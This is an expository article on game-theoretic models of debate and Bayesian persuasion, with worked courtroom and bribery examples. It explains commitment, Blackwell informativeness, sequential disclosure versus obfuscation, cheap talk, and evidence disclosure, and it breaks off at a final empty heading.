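# Commitment to prepared strategies in game-theoretic models of debate

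## How a debate is modelled as a contest to inform an audience

In game theory, a debate is a contest between parties who want an audience to reach different conclusions about the same disputed fact. They cannot pay or threaten the audience, so they can influence only what it learns. In one family of models, known as "Bayesian persuasion" or "information design", each party fixes in advance a rule that determines what the audience will hear under every possible version of the facts. Economists call the party's inability to depart from this rule commitment. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, apply this assumption to a two-sided debate. Their debaters line up experts, write scripts and assemble evidence beforehand, and cannot improvise arguments or steer what their experts say once the debate begins.

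The *state* is the fact in dispute. It may have two values, such as a defendant's guilt or innocence, or a whole range of them, such as how much good a policy would do. Everyone starts by assigning the same probabilities to the possible states, called the *prior*. A *message* is anything the audience then hears that might bear on the state, such as a laboratory result or a witness's answer. An *information structure* is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. A blood test with known error rates is one example. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019) lists other names for an information structure, including signal, experiment and data-generating process.

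An audience that knows the information structure can turn a message into a revised belief, the *posterior*, by Bayes' rule:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

Here P(message) is the overall probability of the message, which is the sum of P(message | state) × P(state) over all the states. How a message changes the audience's belief depends on the rule that produced it. For example, a positive result from a test that comes up positive for everybody doesn't change the audience's belief.

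### One prosecutor and one judge

In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the only party arguing is a prosecutor, who tries to persuade a judge to convict. Both start with a prior probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets utility 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. At even odds she is indifferent, and is assumed to do what the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor gets utility 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

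The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result of this investigation. In the model, his choice of investigation is therefore an information structure, and the judge knows which one he chose.

Suppose he investigates nothing. The judge stays at 0.3 and always acquits. Suppose instead that his investigation always uncovers the truth. The judge then convicts the guilty and nobody else, which gives the prosecutor a conviction with probability 0.3. He can do twice as well with an investigation that produces the message "guilty" whenever the defendant is guilty, and also produces it with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, on average:

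| Message | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Posterior probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guilty" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| "innocent" | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Bayes' rule gives the upper posterior as (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts with probability 0.6.

The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her posteriors are correct, yet she convicts 60 percent of defendants. She gains nothing from the investigation, because 70 of every 100 verdicts are just (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without it.

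The prosecutor settles on these numbers because they leave the judge certain of the defendant's innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the verdicts when she convicts. If some guilty defendants produced the message "innocent", he could move them to "guilty", which would add convictions and make that message more convincing. If the message "guilty" made the judge strictly prefer to convict, he could send it for a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict.

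### Posteriors average to the prior

The prosecutor has a good deal of freedom over what the judge will believe, but he can't move her belief in his favour on average. In the example, her belief that the defendant is guilty ends at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, so its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The average equals the prior for every information structure. The posterior probability of guilt after a message, multiplied by the probability of that message, is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the message occurs. The sum of these products over all the messages is the prior probability that the defendant is guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if its average equals the prior.

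The condition limits how often the prosecutor can win a conviction. The judge convicts only when the posterior is at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts with probability c, the average posterior is at least 0.5 × c. That average must equal 0.3, so c cannot exceed 0.6.

The converse also holds, which makes these models tractable. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some information structure produces it, and they show how to construct that structure. The probability of a message in a state equals the posterior probability of that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior probability of the state. For the message "guilty" and an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before. A modeller can therefore ignore subpoenas and forensic tests and treat the party as if it chose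 a distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. The literature calls this distribution an *outcome*.

How widely a party wants to spread the audience's possible beliefs depends on the shape of its payoff as a function of those beliefs. If the payoff is convex (the curve bends upward), the party does better on average by spreading beliefs than by leaving them at the prior, so it wants to reveal everything. If the payoff is concave, it wants to reveal nothing. The prosecutor's payoff is neither convex nor concave, because it is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and jumps to 1 from there on. His best rule leaves the audience with a belief of either 0 or 0.5. His expected payoff is 0.6, the height at the prior of 0.3 of a straight line joining the payoffs at those two beliefs.

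### When one rule is more informative than another

Comparing debates by how much the audience learns requires a definition of "more informative". Under the usual one, from the statistician David Blackwell, an information structure is more informative than any garbled version of itself. *Garbling* means randomly altering messages using only the messages themselves, with no other knowledge of the case. For example, suppose a clerk reports to the judge the results of an investigation that always uncovers the truth. The clerk passes on every "guilty" unchanged but changes each "innocent" to "guilty" with probability 3/7. The judge then gets the same information as under the prosecutor's best rule, so that rule is a garbling of the full investigation.

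*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two further conditions, each equivalent to this one. The first is that any plan of action achievable with the garbled structure is also achievable with the original. The second is that every Bayesian decision maker, with any prior and any stakes, likes the original at least as well. The preference need not be strict, since the judge in the example gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation compared with no investigation. A judge who valued convicting the guilty 1.5 times as much would convict at any posterior of 0.4 or higher, and the investigation would raise her expected utility from 0.7 to 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.85.

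In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined one experiment as at least as informative as another if a statistician could do at least as well with it in every decision problem. He showed that an experiment is at least as informative as any of its garblings, but he could prove the converse only for two states. Others extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

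The order is partial, so many pairs of structures cannot be ranked. For example, the prosecutor's best rule sometimes leaves the judge certain of innocence but never certain of guilt. An investigation that never incriminates an innocent defendant, and incriminates only one guilty defendant in three, sometimes leaves the judge certain of guilt but never certain of innocence. Adding noise to a signal cannot create certainty, so neither structure is a garbling of the other. Which one a decision maker prefers depends on the decision she faces.

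Every structure lies between *full disclosure*, where the audience learns the state, and *no disclosure*, where it learns nothing and its posterior equals its prior whatever it hears.

In the debate model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the audience cares only about its expected value. Suppose every value is equally likely. With no disclosure, the audience's expected state is 1/2. If a rule reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/2, the expected state is 1/4 or 3/4, with equal chances. With full disclosure, the expected state equals the actual state, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The expected state averages 1/2 in all three cases, but its distribution is more spread out in each case than in the one before. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread, and Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk use it to define "more informative".

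When the state can take a continuum of values rather than two, the audience's expected states must do more than average out correctly. An outcome is feasible only if full disclosure is a mean-preserving spread of it. For example, no rule could leave this audience expecting 0 half the time and 1 the other half, even though the average would be 1/2, because the state itself is hardly ever that extreme.

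### Adding an opponent

A prosecutor with no opponent decides alone what the judge will learn. Kamenica points to a long tradition in law and politics of expecting competition to improve on this. People have used that expectation to argue for a free press and adversarial trials, and a model needs at least two parties to test it.

The parties in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model are an *accuser* and a *respondent*, who might be arguing over an economic policy or over whether an accusation against one of them is true. The *audience* is a large population of citizens, each of whom supports one of the parties. High values of the state favour the accuser. Each citizen has a type t, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far they lean towards the respondent. If the expected state after the debate is x, a citizen of type t gets x − t from supporting the accuser and 0 from supporting the respondent,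 so citizens whose type is below x support the accuser. Each party wants more supporters but need not value each additional one equally. For example, a party that mainly wants a majority cares mostly about the citizens near the middle.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference an opponent makes. Suppose states and types are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an expected state of 0.6 wins the accuser the support of 60 percent of citizens, and that she needs 60 percent to win. (The model uses smooth payoffs, which can approximate such a threshold as closely as one likes.) With no opponent, she would copy the prosecutor and reveal only whether the state is above 0.2. States from 0.2 to 1 average 0.6, so she would win with probability 0.8.

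If the respondent can add information, he only needs to single out the states above 0.99. The remaining states, from 0.2 to 0.99, average 0.595, which is just short of what the accuser needs, so her chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.01. If he can instead blur what she reveals, he can merge all her messages into one, which leaves the citizens' estimate at 1/2 and the accuser with no chance of winning. Her plan does badly in both cases, and an accuser who foresees the reply will prepare a different one.

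Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk distinguish two kinds of reply. In *sequential disclosure*, the respondent can only add to the accuser's information, while in *sequential obfuscation* he can only blur it. They call the first kind of argument constructive and the second toxic.

A model with two parties also needs a rule for how their messages combine. If both sides order the same test, for example, the audience could get one result or two independent ones. Kamenica raises this difficulty for models in which the parties choose at the same time. It does not arise here, because the respondent's strategy can depend on the accuser's message as well as on the state. For the same reason, the citizens need to hear only the respondent's message. Under disclosure they can work out the accuser's message from his, and under obfuscation they receive her message only in the blurred form he gives it.

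The order of events is as follows.

1. The accuser chooses a strategy.
2. The respondent sees that strategy and chooses his own.
3. Chance draws the state from the prior.
4. The accuser's strategy produces a message, and then the respondent's strategy produces one.
5. The citizens, who know both strategies, hear the respondent's message, work out the expected state and choose a side.

Because the draw comes third, both parties choose their rules without knowing the facts, and they must follow those rules even if the facts make them regret the choice. If the draw came first and the prosecutor could see the result and ignore his rule, he would report "guilty" for every innocent defendant too. The judge would then stop believing the report and convict nobody.

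## What a prepared strategy fixes and what it leaves open

Both parties in the debate model fix their strategies in advance. Fixing a strategy in advance can mean several different restrictions, and a debate can satisfy some without the others.

### The two strategies

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk write θ for the state and Θ for the set of all possible states. M_A is the set of messages that the accuser's side might produce, and M_R is the corresponding set for the respondent's side. The accuser's strategy is a function:

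φ_A : Θ → Δ(M_A)

Δ(M_A) is the set of probability distributions over her messages. The function φ_A assigns one of these distributions to each state, so φ_A(m | θ) is the probability of message m when the state is θ. The prosecutor's best rule has this form, with φ_A("guilty" | innocent) = 3/7.

The respondent's strategy has a second input:

φ_R : Θ × M_A → Δ(M_R)

Θ × M_A is the set of all pairs of a state and a message from the accuser. For each pair, φ_R gives the probability of every message the respondent might send. The respondent therefore prepares a reply to every message the accuser might send, and that reply can also vary with the state.

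M_A contains a message for every state, so the accuser can always ensure that the audience learns the truth. M_R contains a message for every combination of a state and an accuser's message, so the respondent can reveal both the truth and what the accuser said.

The respondent sees the accuser's whole strategy φ_A before choosing φ_R, so his choice can also depend on it. For example, he can prepare differently for a strict auditor than for a lenient one, before either has reported anything.

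### A script for two states and two messages

Suppose an accuser claims that a payment to a minister was a bribe, and the respondent, who leads the minister's party, claims it was a loan. Neither knows the truth, and everyone initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The accuser hires an auditor, who will report either "irregular" or "clean". The auditor reports "irregular" with probability 0.8 if the payment was a bribe and 0.4 if it was a loan.

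The respondent knows these probabilities. He arranges for a bank to search its archive for a loan agreement if the audit goes badly. If the payment was a bribe, there is no agreement to find. If it was a loan, the search turns one up half the time. His script is:

| Accuser's message | Reply if it was a bribe | Reply if it was a loan |
|---|---|---|
| "irregular" | "no agreement found" (probability 1) | "agreement found" (1/2) or "no agreement found" (1/2) |
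| "clean" | no reply (probability 1) | no reply (probability 1) |

The respondent fills in all four cells without knowing which column applies. His reply can depend on a fact he doesn't know because he chooses only the search, and the archive's contents determine what it finds.

Citizens who hear "irregular" and nothing else put the probability of a bribe at 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Their estimate falls to 0 if the bank then finds an agreement, and rises to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, if it finds none. Citizens who hear "clean" put the probability at 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. These three outcomes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the average belief is 0.5, the same as the prior.

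This script adds information, so it belongs to sequential disclosure. Under sequential obfuscation, the respondent can work only with the accuser's message, so both columns of his table would be the same. For example, he could have supporters ready to drown out the auditor's report whatever its findings, and the citizens' belief would stay at 1/2.

### Four restrictions in one phrase

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk divide their assumption into two parts: the parties cannot alter their messages during the debate or lie outright, and they have no private information when they choose their strategies. It helps to divide the assumption further, into four parts.

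Once the debate begins, a party can use only the arguments and evidence it prepared beforehand. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) relaxes this restriction. The sender still publicly commits to an experiment, but can then privately run more experiments and choose which of the additional results to show. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run. If she is uncertain enough about this, and if the sender could gain from selective disclosure after running the experiment that is best under full commitment, no equilibrium gives him his full-commitment payoff.

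The prosecutor with the 3/7 rule could not gain this way. His message "innocent" makes the judge certain that the defendant is innocent, so no further test can change her mind, and after "guilty" she already convicts. So whether the ban on new evidence matters depends on what the original experiment leaves in doubt.

A party chooses the expert and the questions, but not the answers. It can still choose an expert whose answers are vague or biased, because the model allows a party to hide or garble information. Lying therefore has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A prosecutor lies if his test comes out "innocent" and he reports "guilty". He does not lie by using a test that labels three in seven innocent defendants "guilty", because the judge knows the error rate and allows for it.

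A party cannot change its mind after chance draws the state. This restriction applies to the party's own conduct, such as whether it calls a witness or reads out a prepared page. Independent experts alone do not enforce it, because even if they have complete integrity, the party could still decide on the morning of the debate which of them should appear.

*A party has no private knowledge when it prepares its script.* Without this restriction, a party that cannot change a word of its script could still have known, when writing it, that the defendant was guilty. The audience might then draw conclusions from the choice of script as well as from the messages. This restriction limits what a party knows before it chooses a script, while the others limit what it can do afterwards.

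### Having a plan and being held to it

In game theory, every player has a strategy, even if she can't commit to anything. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player would do in every situation in which she might have to move, including situations that her own earlier moves rule out. A complete strategy for chess, for example, would specify a move for every position that could arise on the player's turn. She could still change her mind when a position came up, unless she had committed to the strategy, and most games don't let players commit in this way.

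In a formal model, a player is committed to a strategy because they have no later move. In the debate, once the accuser has chosen φ_A and the respondent has chosen φ_R, only the citizens still have a decision to make.

The same strategy can appear in a game without commitment. Suppose chance draws the state and the prosecutor sees it before deciding what to report. His strategy is still a function from states to probabilities of messages, and he can still plan to report every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones as guilty. In this game, however, he isn't bound by that plan, and he would drop it whenever the defendant was innocent. Because both games contain the same function, a reader has to check the order of moves to tell whether the prosecutor is committed.

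Commitment in the debate model binds the respondent to φ_R only once he has chosen it. He cannot commit in advance to choosing a particular φ_R in response to the accuser's preparations. If he tells her, "Leave that point vague and I will too," she has to consider whether he will still want to once she has done so.

An example in Li and Norman's *Sequential persuasion* (2021) shows the harm this inability can do. In the paper's model, any number of parties, called senders, add information one after another for a single decision maker, and each sender's experiment is binding once chosen. The example has two states and two senders. Suppose the decision maker's belief, meaning the probability she gives to one of the states, starts above 2/3.

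If sender 2 moves last, sender 1 chooses an experiment that leaves the receiver with a belief of either 2/3 or 1. Sender 2 then adds nothing, because he does not want to refine a belief of 2/3. Both senders do at least as well as if the receiver had learned the truth.

If sender 1 moves last, he wants to refine a belief of 2/3 by splitting it into 1/2 and 1. He has a similar opportunity at any belief short of certainty, and his additions always leave sender 2 with the lowest possible payoff. Sender 2 therefore reveals everything at the start. Sender 1 could avoid this with a binding promise to leave a belief of 2/3 unchanged, but he cannot make one because he chooses his experiment only after seeing sender 2's.

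### Why seeing the other side's plan is enough

Li and Norman explain why a reply written before hearing the other side can be a good substitute for one written afterward. In their model, each sender sees the earlier senders' experiments but not their results, because the state is drawn at random only after every sender has chosen an experiment. Even so, each sender acts as if he had seen the earlier results and responded to them.

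They represent an experiment by drawing a line from 0 to 1 for each state and cutting it into segments, each labelled with a message. A random point on the line determines the message, so the length of a segment is the probability of its message in that state. For the auditor, the segment labelled "irregular" runs from 0 to 0.8 on the line for a bribe and from 0 to 0.4 on the line for a loan. The rest of each line is labelled "clean".

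A later sender adds information by cutting these segments further. In his script, the respondent cuts the "irregular" segment on the loan line at 0.2 and labels one part "agreement found" and the other "no agreement found". He labels the whole "irregular" segment on the bribe line "no agreement found" and leaves the "clean" segments unchanged. The script therefore sets different responses to "irregular" and "clean" before he hears either.

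Li and Norman (2019), in an earlier version of *Sequential Persuasion*, point out that such a cut is informative only if it takes a different share of the segment in different states. The label "agreement found" takes half of the "irregular" segment on the loan line and none on the bribe line. If it took half on both, the reply would be no more informative than a coin toss, and the citizens' belief would stay at 2/3.

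The respondent would gain nothing by waiting for the audit before writing his reply. Under sequential disclosure the citizens see the auditor's report, so their belief after "irregular" depends only on the table's row for "irregular". The best entry for that row is therefore the same whether he writes it before the audit, along with the other row, or afterwards. He must still write it without knowing the state.

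Waiting would make a difference under obfuscation, which Li and Norman's argument does not cover because their senders can only add information. Suppose the respondent could read the auditor's report before deciding whether to start the uproar, and could choose to let the citizens see the report. He would let a clean report through, so the citizens would take any uproar as a sign that the auditor had reported "irregular", and would move to 2/3. The uproar keeps the citizens at 1/2 only if the respondent has to start it after a clean report as well. A respondent who wants to blur the accuser's message therefore needs to be bound to his reply before he knows the message.

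*Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu 2021) uses the other order of events. Chance draws the state first, though nobody sees it, and each sender then sees the earlier experiments and their results before choosing his own. In Wu's version of the courtroom example, a defence attorney sees the prosecutor's investigation and its findings before choosing his own. If the prosecutor's investigation is biased, it leaves the judge uncertain, and the attorney can exploit this with an investigation biased towards acquittal. The prosecutor's only optimal choice is therefore to reveal everything himself.

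It makes no substantive difference whether the state is drawn before or after the parties choose their strategies, as long as no party learns it before choosing. "Before the state is drawn" therefore means "before the parties can find out the state". A trial can fit this assumption even though its facts are settled long before the lawyers begin to prepare.

Putting the draw last simplifies the analysis. All the senders have the same information whenever one of them chooses, so the model doesn't have to specify what each believes the others know. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game, can then be applied directly. When the draw comes first, the unknown state links all the later choices, so none of them forms a self-contained part to which the requirement could apply. Wu calls the solution in the working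 paper subgame-perfect but also specifies how players update their beliefs. The published version, *Sequential Bayesian persuasion* (Wu 2023), uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which includes those beliefs in the solution.

Drawing the state last also shortens the record of play, because a history then lists only the experiments, each refining the ones before it, and not their results. Li and Norman say that this choice, together with the segmented lines, drastically simplifies one of their main proofs.

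Real debates often go through several rounds. Li and Norman's example is the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which each side hired an economist to analyse the same data and the two experts released rebuttals of each other's reports. Their model suggests that extra rounds matter less than one might expect. They call a belief stable if none of the senders still to move wants to refine it, and they show that only a sender's last turn affects which beliefs are stable. If three senders speak in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, the stable beliefs are the same as for the order 1, 3, 2, because sender 2 can disclose on his last turn anything he could have disclosed on his earlier one.

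An extra opening turn can still be valuable, because the first sender chooses among the stable beliefs. The result also assumes that each sender can convey as much as he likes in a single turn. Li and Norman think that real courtrooms have rounds of rebuttal because there are limits on how much one argument can convey, or because the parties know different things.

### Four hard cases

A witness can surprise the side that called him even when that side follows its strategy. If an accuser hires an auditor who reports "clean" with probability 0.4, that report is one of her messages even though it hurts her. She may regret hiring him, but she cannot suppress the report or look for another auditor. But if the witness says something to which nobody had assigned any probability, neither party's strategy provides for it, so the definition does not cover arguments that nobody had thought of.

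A party can foresee a rebuttal without preparing it. Suppose the respondent realised that the auditor might report "irregular", and knew that a loan agreement might exist, but never asked the bank to search. His table then has "no reply" in the row for "irregular", and he has to keep to it. If he telephones the bank during the debate, he is producing new evidence and the assumption fails. In the model, though, such a gap is always a choice, because preparation uses no resources and there are enough messages for every contingency. A real party with only one week and two lawyers will leave gaps that it would rather have filled.

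A speaker who drops a prepared point may or may not be keeping to his strategy. The respondent in the example prepares a bank search and calls it off after a clean audit, as his table specifies. If he instead decided this on the spot, he would be changing his mind, even though he had invented nothing and said nothing false. Citizens who don't know he can change his mind will misread his silence, because they interpret it by the rule they think he is following.

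An audience that expects a speaker to be selective can allow for it. In the prosecutor's example, suppose he runs his test twice on each defendant and shows the judge only the more incriminating result. If each run wrongly incriminates an innocent defendant with probability 3/7, the probability that at least one of two independent runs does so is 1 − (4/7)², or about 0.67. A judge who knows about the second run then puts the probability of guilt at about 0.39 after seeing a "guilty" result, and acquits. If each run's error rate is instead about 0.244, the probability that at least one run incriminates an innocent defendant is 3/7, and the judge convicts as often as she did under commitment.

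*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches a more general result of this kind. Its sender can run a given number of experiments. She repeats one experiment and discloses one of the results. In some cases she also runs an experiment that reveals the state to her, and uses it only to decide which result to disclose. With a suitable choice of the repeated experiment, the solution is still the same as under full commitment. The freedom to drop a point therefore violates the assumption but does not always change what the audience learns.

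An expert who randomises fits the definition, since a strategy assigns probabilities to messages. The randomness can come from a coin, from sampling error, or from a search that finds only half of the documents that exist, as long as the party cannot overrule the result. In ordinary games, a player who randomises between two actions in equilibrium has to be indifferent between them, or she would take the better one. The prosecutor is not indifferent, because he prefers the message "guilty" even when the defendant is innocent. His strategy still requires the message "innocent" to come up four times in seven when the defendant is innocent. He can get that frequency from a test with a known error rate, but not from his own discretion.

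## How commitment differs from cheap talk and from disclosing evidence

A prosecutor who cannot bind himself to a rule can still try to persuade the judge. He might find out whether the defendant is guilty and tell her, or he might show her proof. Economists modeled both methods decades before Kamenica and Gentzkow published their model, and the same prosecutor gets very different conviction rates under the two methods.

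### Two questions about a speaker

The models differ in whether the speaker can send a false message, and in whether he chooses his message after learning the state or must follow a rule he announced beforehand. These differences give four cases. The figures below are the highest probability of conviction the prosecutor can get in each, with a prior of 0.3 and a judge who convicts at 0.5, as before.

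| | Speaker chooses after learning the state | Speaker must follow an announced rule |
|---|---|---|
| He can send any message in any state | Cheap talk: 0 | Bayesian persuasion: 0.6 |
| He can send a message only if it is true | Disclosure of evidence: 0.3 | Commitment with evidence: 0.6 |

The standard model of cheap talk is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's, from 1982. In it, the speaker can say anything without penalty, whatever he knows. In the disclosure models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Some models fall between these two. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention one by Navin Kartik, in which the speaker can lie but faces a larger penalty the further his message is from the truth.

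Proof and commitment restrict different things. A speaker who can say only what he can prove can still keep quiet when the truth would hurt him, but a speaker who must follow a rule doesn't have that freedom. Economists often place models of cheap talk, disclosure and commitment on a single scale of commitment anyway. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, for example, describe experts who can prove some of their statements as having "a limited commitment power".

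### Cheap talk: no convictions

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can say whatever he likes. He wants a conviction either way, so he always picks a message that is most likely to produce one. Every message he uses must therefore lead to a conviction with the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the judge would have to be willing to convict after each of these messages, so her posterior probability of guilt would always be at least 0.5. This is impossible because her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3. She therefore acquits whatever he says.

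Cheap talk fails here because the prosecutor wants the same verdict in both states. Crawford and Sobel's speaker wants different actions in different states, and he can convey some information. Suppose an adviser knows the right size of a budget, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The minister wants to spend the right amount, and the adviser wants her to spend 0.1 more. If she believed any exact figure he gave her, he would exaggerate. But he can credibly tell her whether the right amount is above or below 0.3. She then spends the average of that range, which is 0.65 if he says above and 0.15 if he says below. If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers 0.15 when the right amount is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

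He cannot credibly be more precise, because with this bias each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it, and three such ranges do not fit between 0 and 1.

An accuser who addresses the citizens alone is in the prosecutor's position. She wants as much support as possible in every state, so she would always make whichever unproved claim raised the citizens' estimate the most. With no informed opponent to contradict her, her claims therefore don't change their estimate.

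### Evidence: the guilty and nobody else

Now suppose the prosecutor knows the truth and can either prove it or keep quiet. If silence sometimes led to a conviction, he would keep quiet about every innocent defendant. The probability of guilt after silence would then be 0.3 if he also kept quiet about every guilty defendant, and lower if he proved the guilt of any of them. The judge would acquit in either case. So silence never leads to a conviction, the prosecutor proves guilt whenever he can, and the judge convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

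The judge learns the truth although nobody forces the prosecutor to reveal it. Grossman and Milgrom found the general argument for this, which economists call unravelling. Suppose an accuser knows the state, a number between 0 and 1, and can either prove it to the citizens or say nothing. If the citizens assume that a silent accuser has an average state, 1/2, then every accuser whose state is above 1/2 does better to prove it. Only accusers with states below 1/2 would stay silent. Their average state is 1/4, so those with states above 1/4 would prove theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until the citizens take silence to mean a state of 0.

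Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that this argument works only if the speaker gains from every improvement in the audience's response and the audience can respond a little more favourably to slightly better news. The second condition holds when a shopper decides how much to buy, but not when the shopper decides only whether to buy. In that case, a seller with an excellent product may not mind being taken for one with a good product.

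Unravelling can leave the accuser worse off than if she could commit to silence. Suppose states and citizens' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that her share of support equals the expected state, and her payoff is the square root of that share. She gets √0.5, about 0.71, if she reveals nothing, but only 2/3 on average if she reveals everything, so she would prefer to commit to silence. Without commitment, she would speak whenever the state was high, and citizens would infer from her silence that it was low.

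### Commitment: twice as many convictions

Some other ways of communicating get the prosecutor the same 0.6 he gets with commitment, but none gets him more. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, no communication game gives a speaker more than commitment does. In any equilibrium, the audience's posteriors average to the prior, so a committed speaker could have produced the same posteriors with a suitable rule.

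The prosecutor has to be committed to the rule that achieves 0.6, because otherwise he would always say "guilty". As Titova and Zhang point out, the rule has him send two messages about innocent defendants, and only one of them gets him a conviction.

Out of 100 defendants, the rule applies the label "guilty" to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so the probability of guilt given that label is exactly one half, the lowest at which the judge will convict. If the prosecutor gave the label to one more innocent defendant and the judge knew about it, the probability would fall to 30/61 and she would acquit all 61. If she did not know, he would gain a conviction. He is therefore tempted to do this in each individual case, but once she expected it, he would lose all 60 convictions.

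### What it means that a committed party cannot lie

The prosecutor's test does not break Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's ban on outright lies, because the judge knows the test's error rate. The label "guilty" only names a test result, and the prosecutor could call it "result A" without changing anything.

The prosecutor could also get his 60 convictions without saying anything false, as in the fourth case in the table. He says "this defendant may or may not be guilty" about every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, and he proves the innocence of the rest. The statement is true of everybody, but because the judge knows his rule, it raises her probability of guilt to 0.5, just as "guilty" did, and she convicts. He gains convictions by grouping some innocent defendants with the guilty ones.

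The judge's beliefs match the frequencies, and in that sense she is not deceived. Kamenica notes that among all the cases in which she assigns guilt a given probability, that proportion of defendants should be guilty. For example, half the defendants she believes guilty with probability 0.5 are guilty. Even among innocent defendants, her average belief in guilt falls from 0.3 to 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21.

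Her beliefs are correct on average, but she can still be misled in a particular case. If an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" result, her estimate of the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and she convicts him.

Her protection also depends on knowing the rule. If she wrongly thought the test was infallible, she would become certain of guilt after every "guilty" result, although half of those defendants were innocent. The prosecutor could then deceive her while reporting each result honestly. This cannot happen in the model, because the audience knows both parties' strategies.

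An audience that reasons this way can avoid being deceived without commitment. Under cheap talk, the prosecutor may call every defendant guilty, which is false 70 percent of the time. The judge therefore disregards the claim and learns nothing from it.

Commitment therefore involves more than being unable to lie. The informed prosecutor with evidence cannot lie either, but he gets only 0.3. To get 0.6, he has to give up his freedom to decide case by case whether to speak.

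### Private results and verifiable reports

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that nobody has to force the prosecutor to hand over unfavourable results, provided that the judge sees which investigation he chose and that he cannot forge its result. In their alternative game, the prosecutor chooses an investigation publicly and sees the result privately. He can then disclose it exactly, say only that it was one of several results, or reveal nothing. The possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as when the judge sees the result herself, whatever the prior and the two sides' preferences.

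Suppose he runs the test with the 3/7 error rate and it comes out "innocent". He would like to hide this, but the judge knows he ran the test and would have shown her a "guilty" result. She takes his silence to mean "innocent" and acquits. When the result is "guilty", he shows it and she convicts. He again gets 0.6.

This is unravelling, but it reveals only the result of the test. The prosecutor cannot be forced to reveal whether the defendant is guilty, because he doesn't know. The informed prosecutor with evidence got only 0.3 because he could prove guilt in every guilty case, so the judge could infer innocence whenever he didn't. By choosing an imprecise test, the prosecutor limits what the judge can infer from his silence.

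A single sender always gets exactly his commitment payoff in this game. He can get at least that much by choosing the investigation that is best under commitment and proving every result, and no communication game gives him more. Withholding some results amounts to choosing a less informative investigation, which he could have chosen at the start.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) applies the same equivalence to several senders who choose their experiments simultaneously. Each sender sees his own result privately and sends a verifiable message about it. In pure-strategy equilibria, where no sender randomises over experiments, the outcomes are the same as if the receiver saw all the results. Kamenica credits the equivalence to *Disclosure of endogenous information* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017).

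The 2016 model rests on strong assumptions. Experiments cost nothing, and every sender can choose any experiment, including one whose results are correlated in any way with the other senders' results. No sender has private information when choosing an experiment. For every result, there is a message that proves it. The receiver processes every message without effort, so no sender can drown out another with useless messages.

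That last condition limits how far the equivalence applies to the debate model, because under sequential obfuscation the respondent can drown out the accuser. A respondent who starts an uproar isn't reporting the result of an experiment, and citizens can't recover the accuser's message by being suspicious of the respondent. The equivalence is more relevant to sequential disclosure, where the respondent can only add information. Even there, the accuser and respondent choose in turn, whereas Gentzkow and Kamenica's senders choose at the same time.

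The equivalence also fails if the choice of investigation is secret. A prosecutor could then swap the agreed test for one that always returns "guilty" and show the judge a genuine certificate of the result. Escudé (2023) analyses a sender who learns covertly and has a limited ability to misreport what she finds. In equilibrium, something must deter her from making her messages less informative than the receiver believes.

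Kamenica doubts that the equivalence matters much in practice. He thinks the model with full commitment describes the real institution more closely in most applications. A school, for example, publishes its grading policy and then applies it. For a debate, however, the equivalence makes the commitment assumption easier to check. An observer can ask whether the audience knows which expert a party hired and whether the party could forge the expert's report, without having to judge whether the party has the will to keep a promise.

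### When evidence alone is enough

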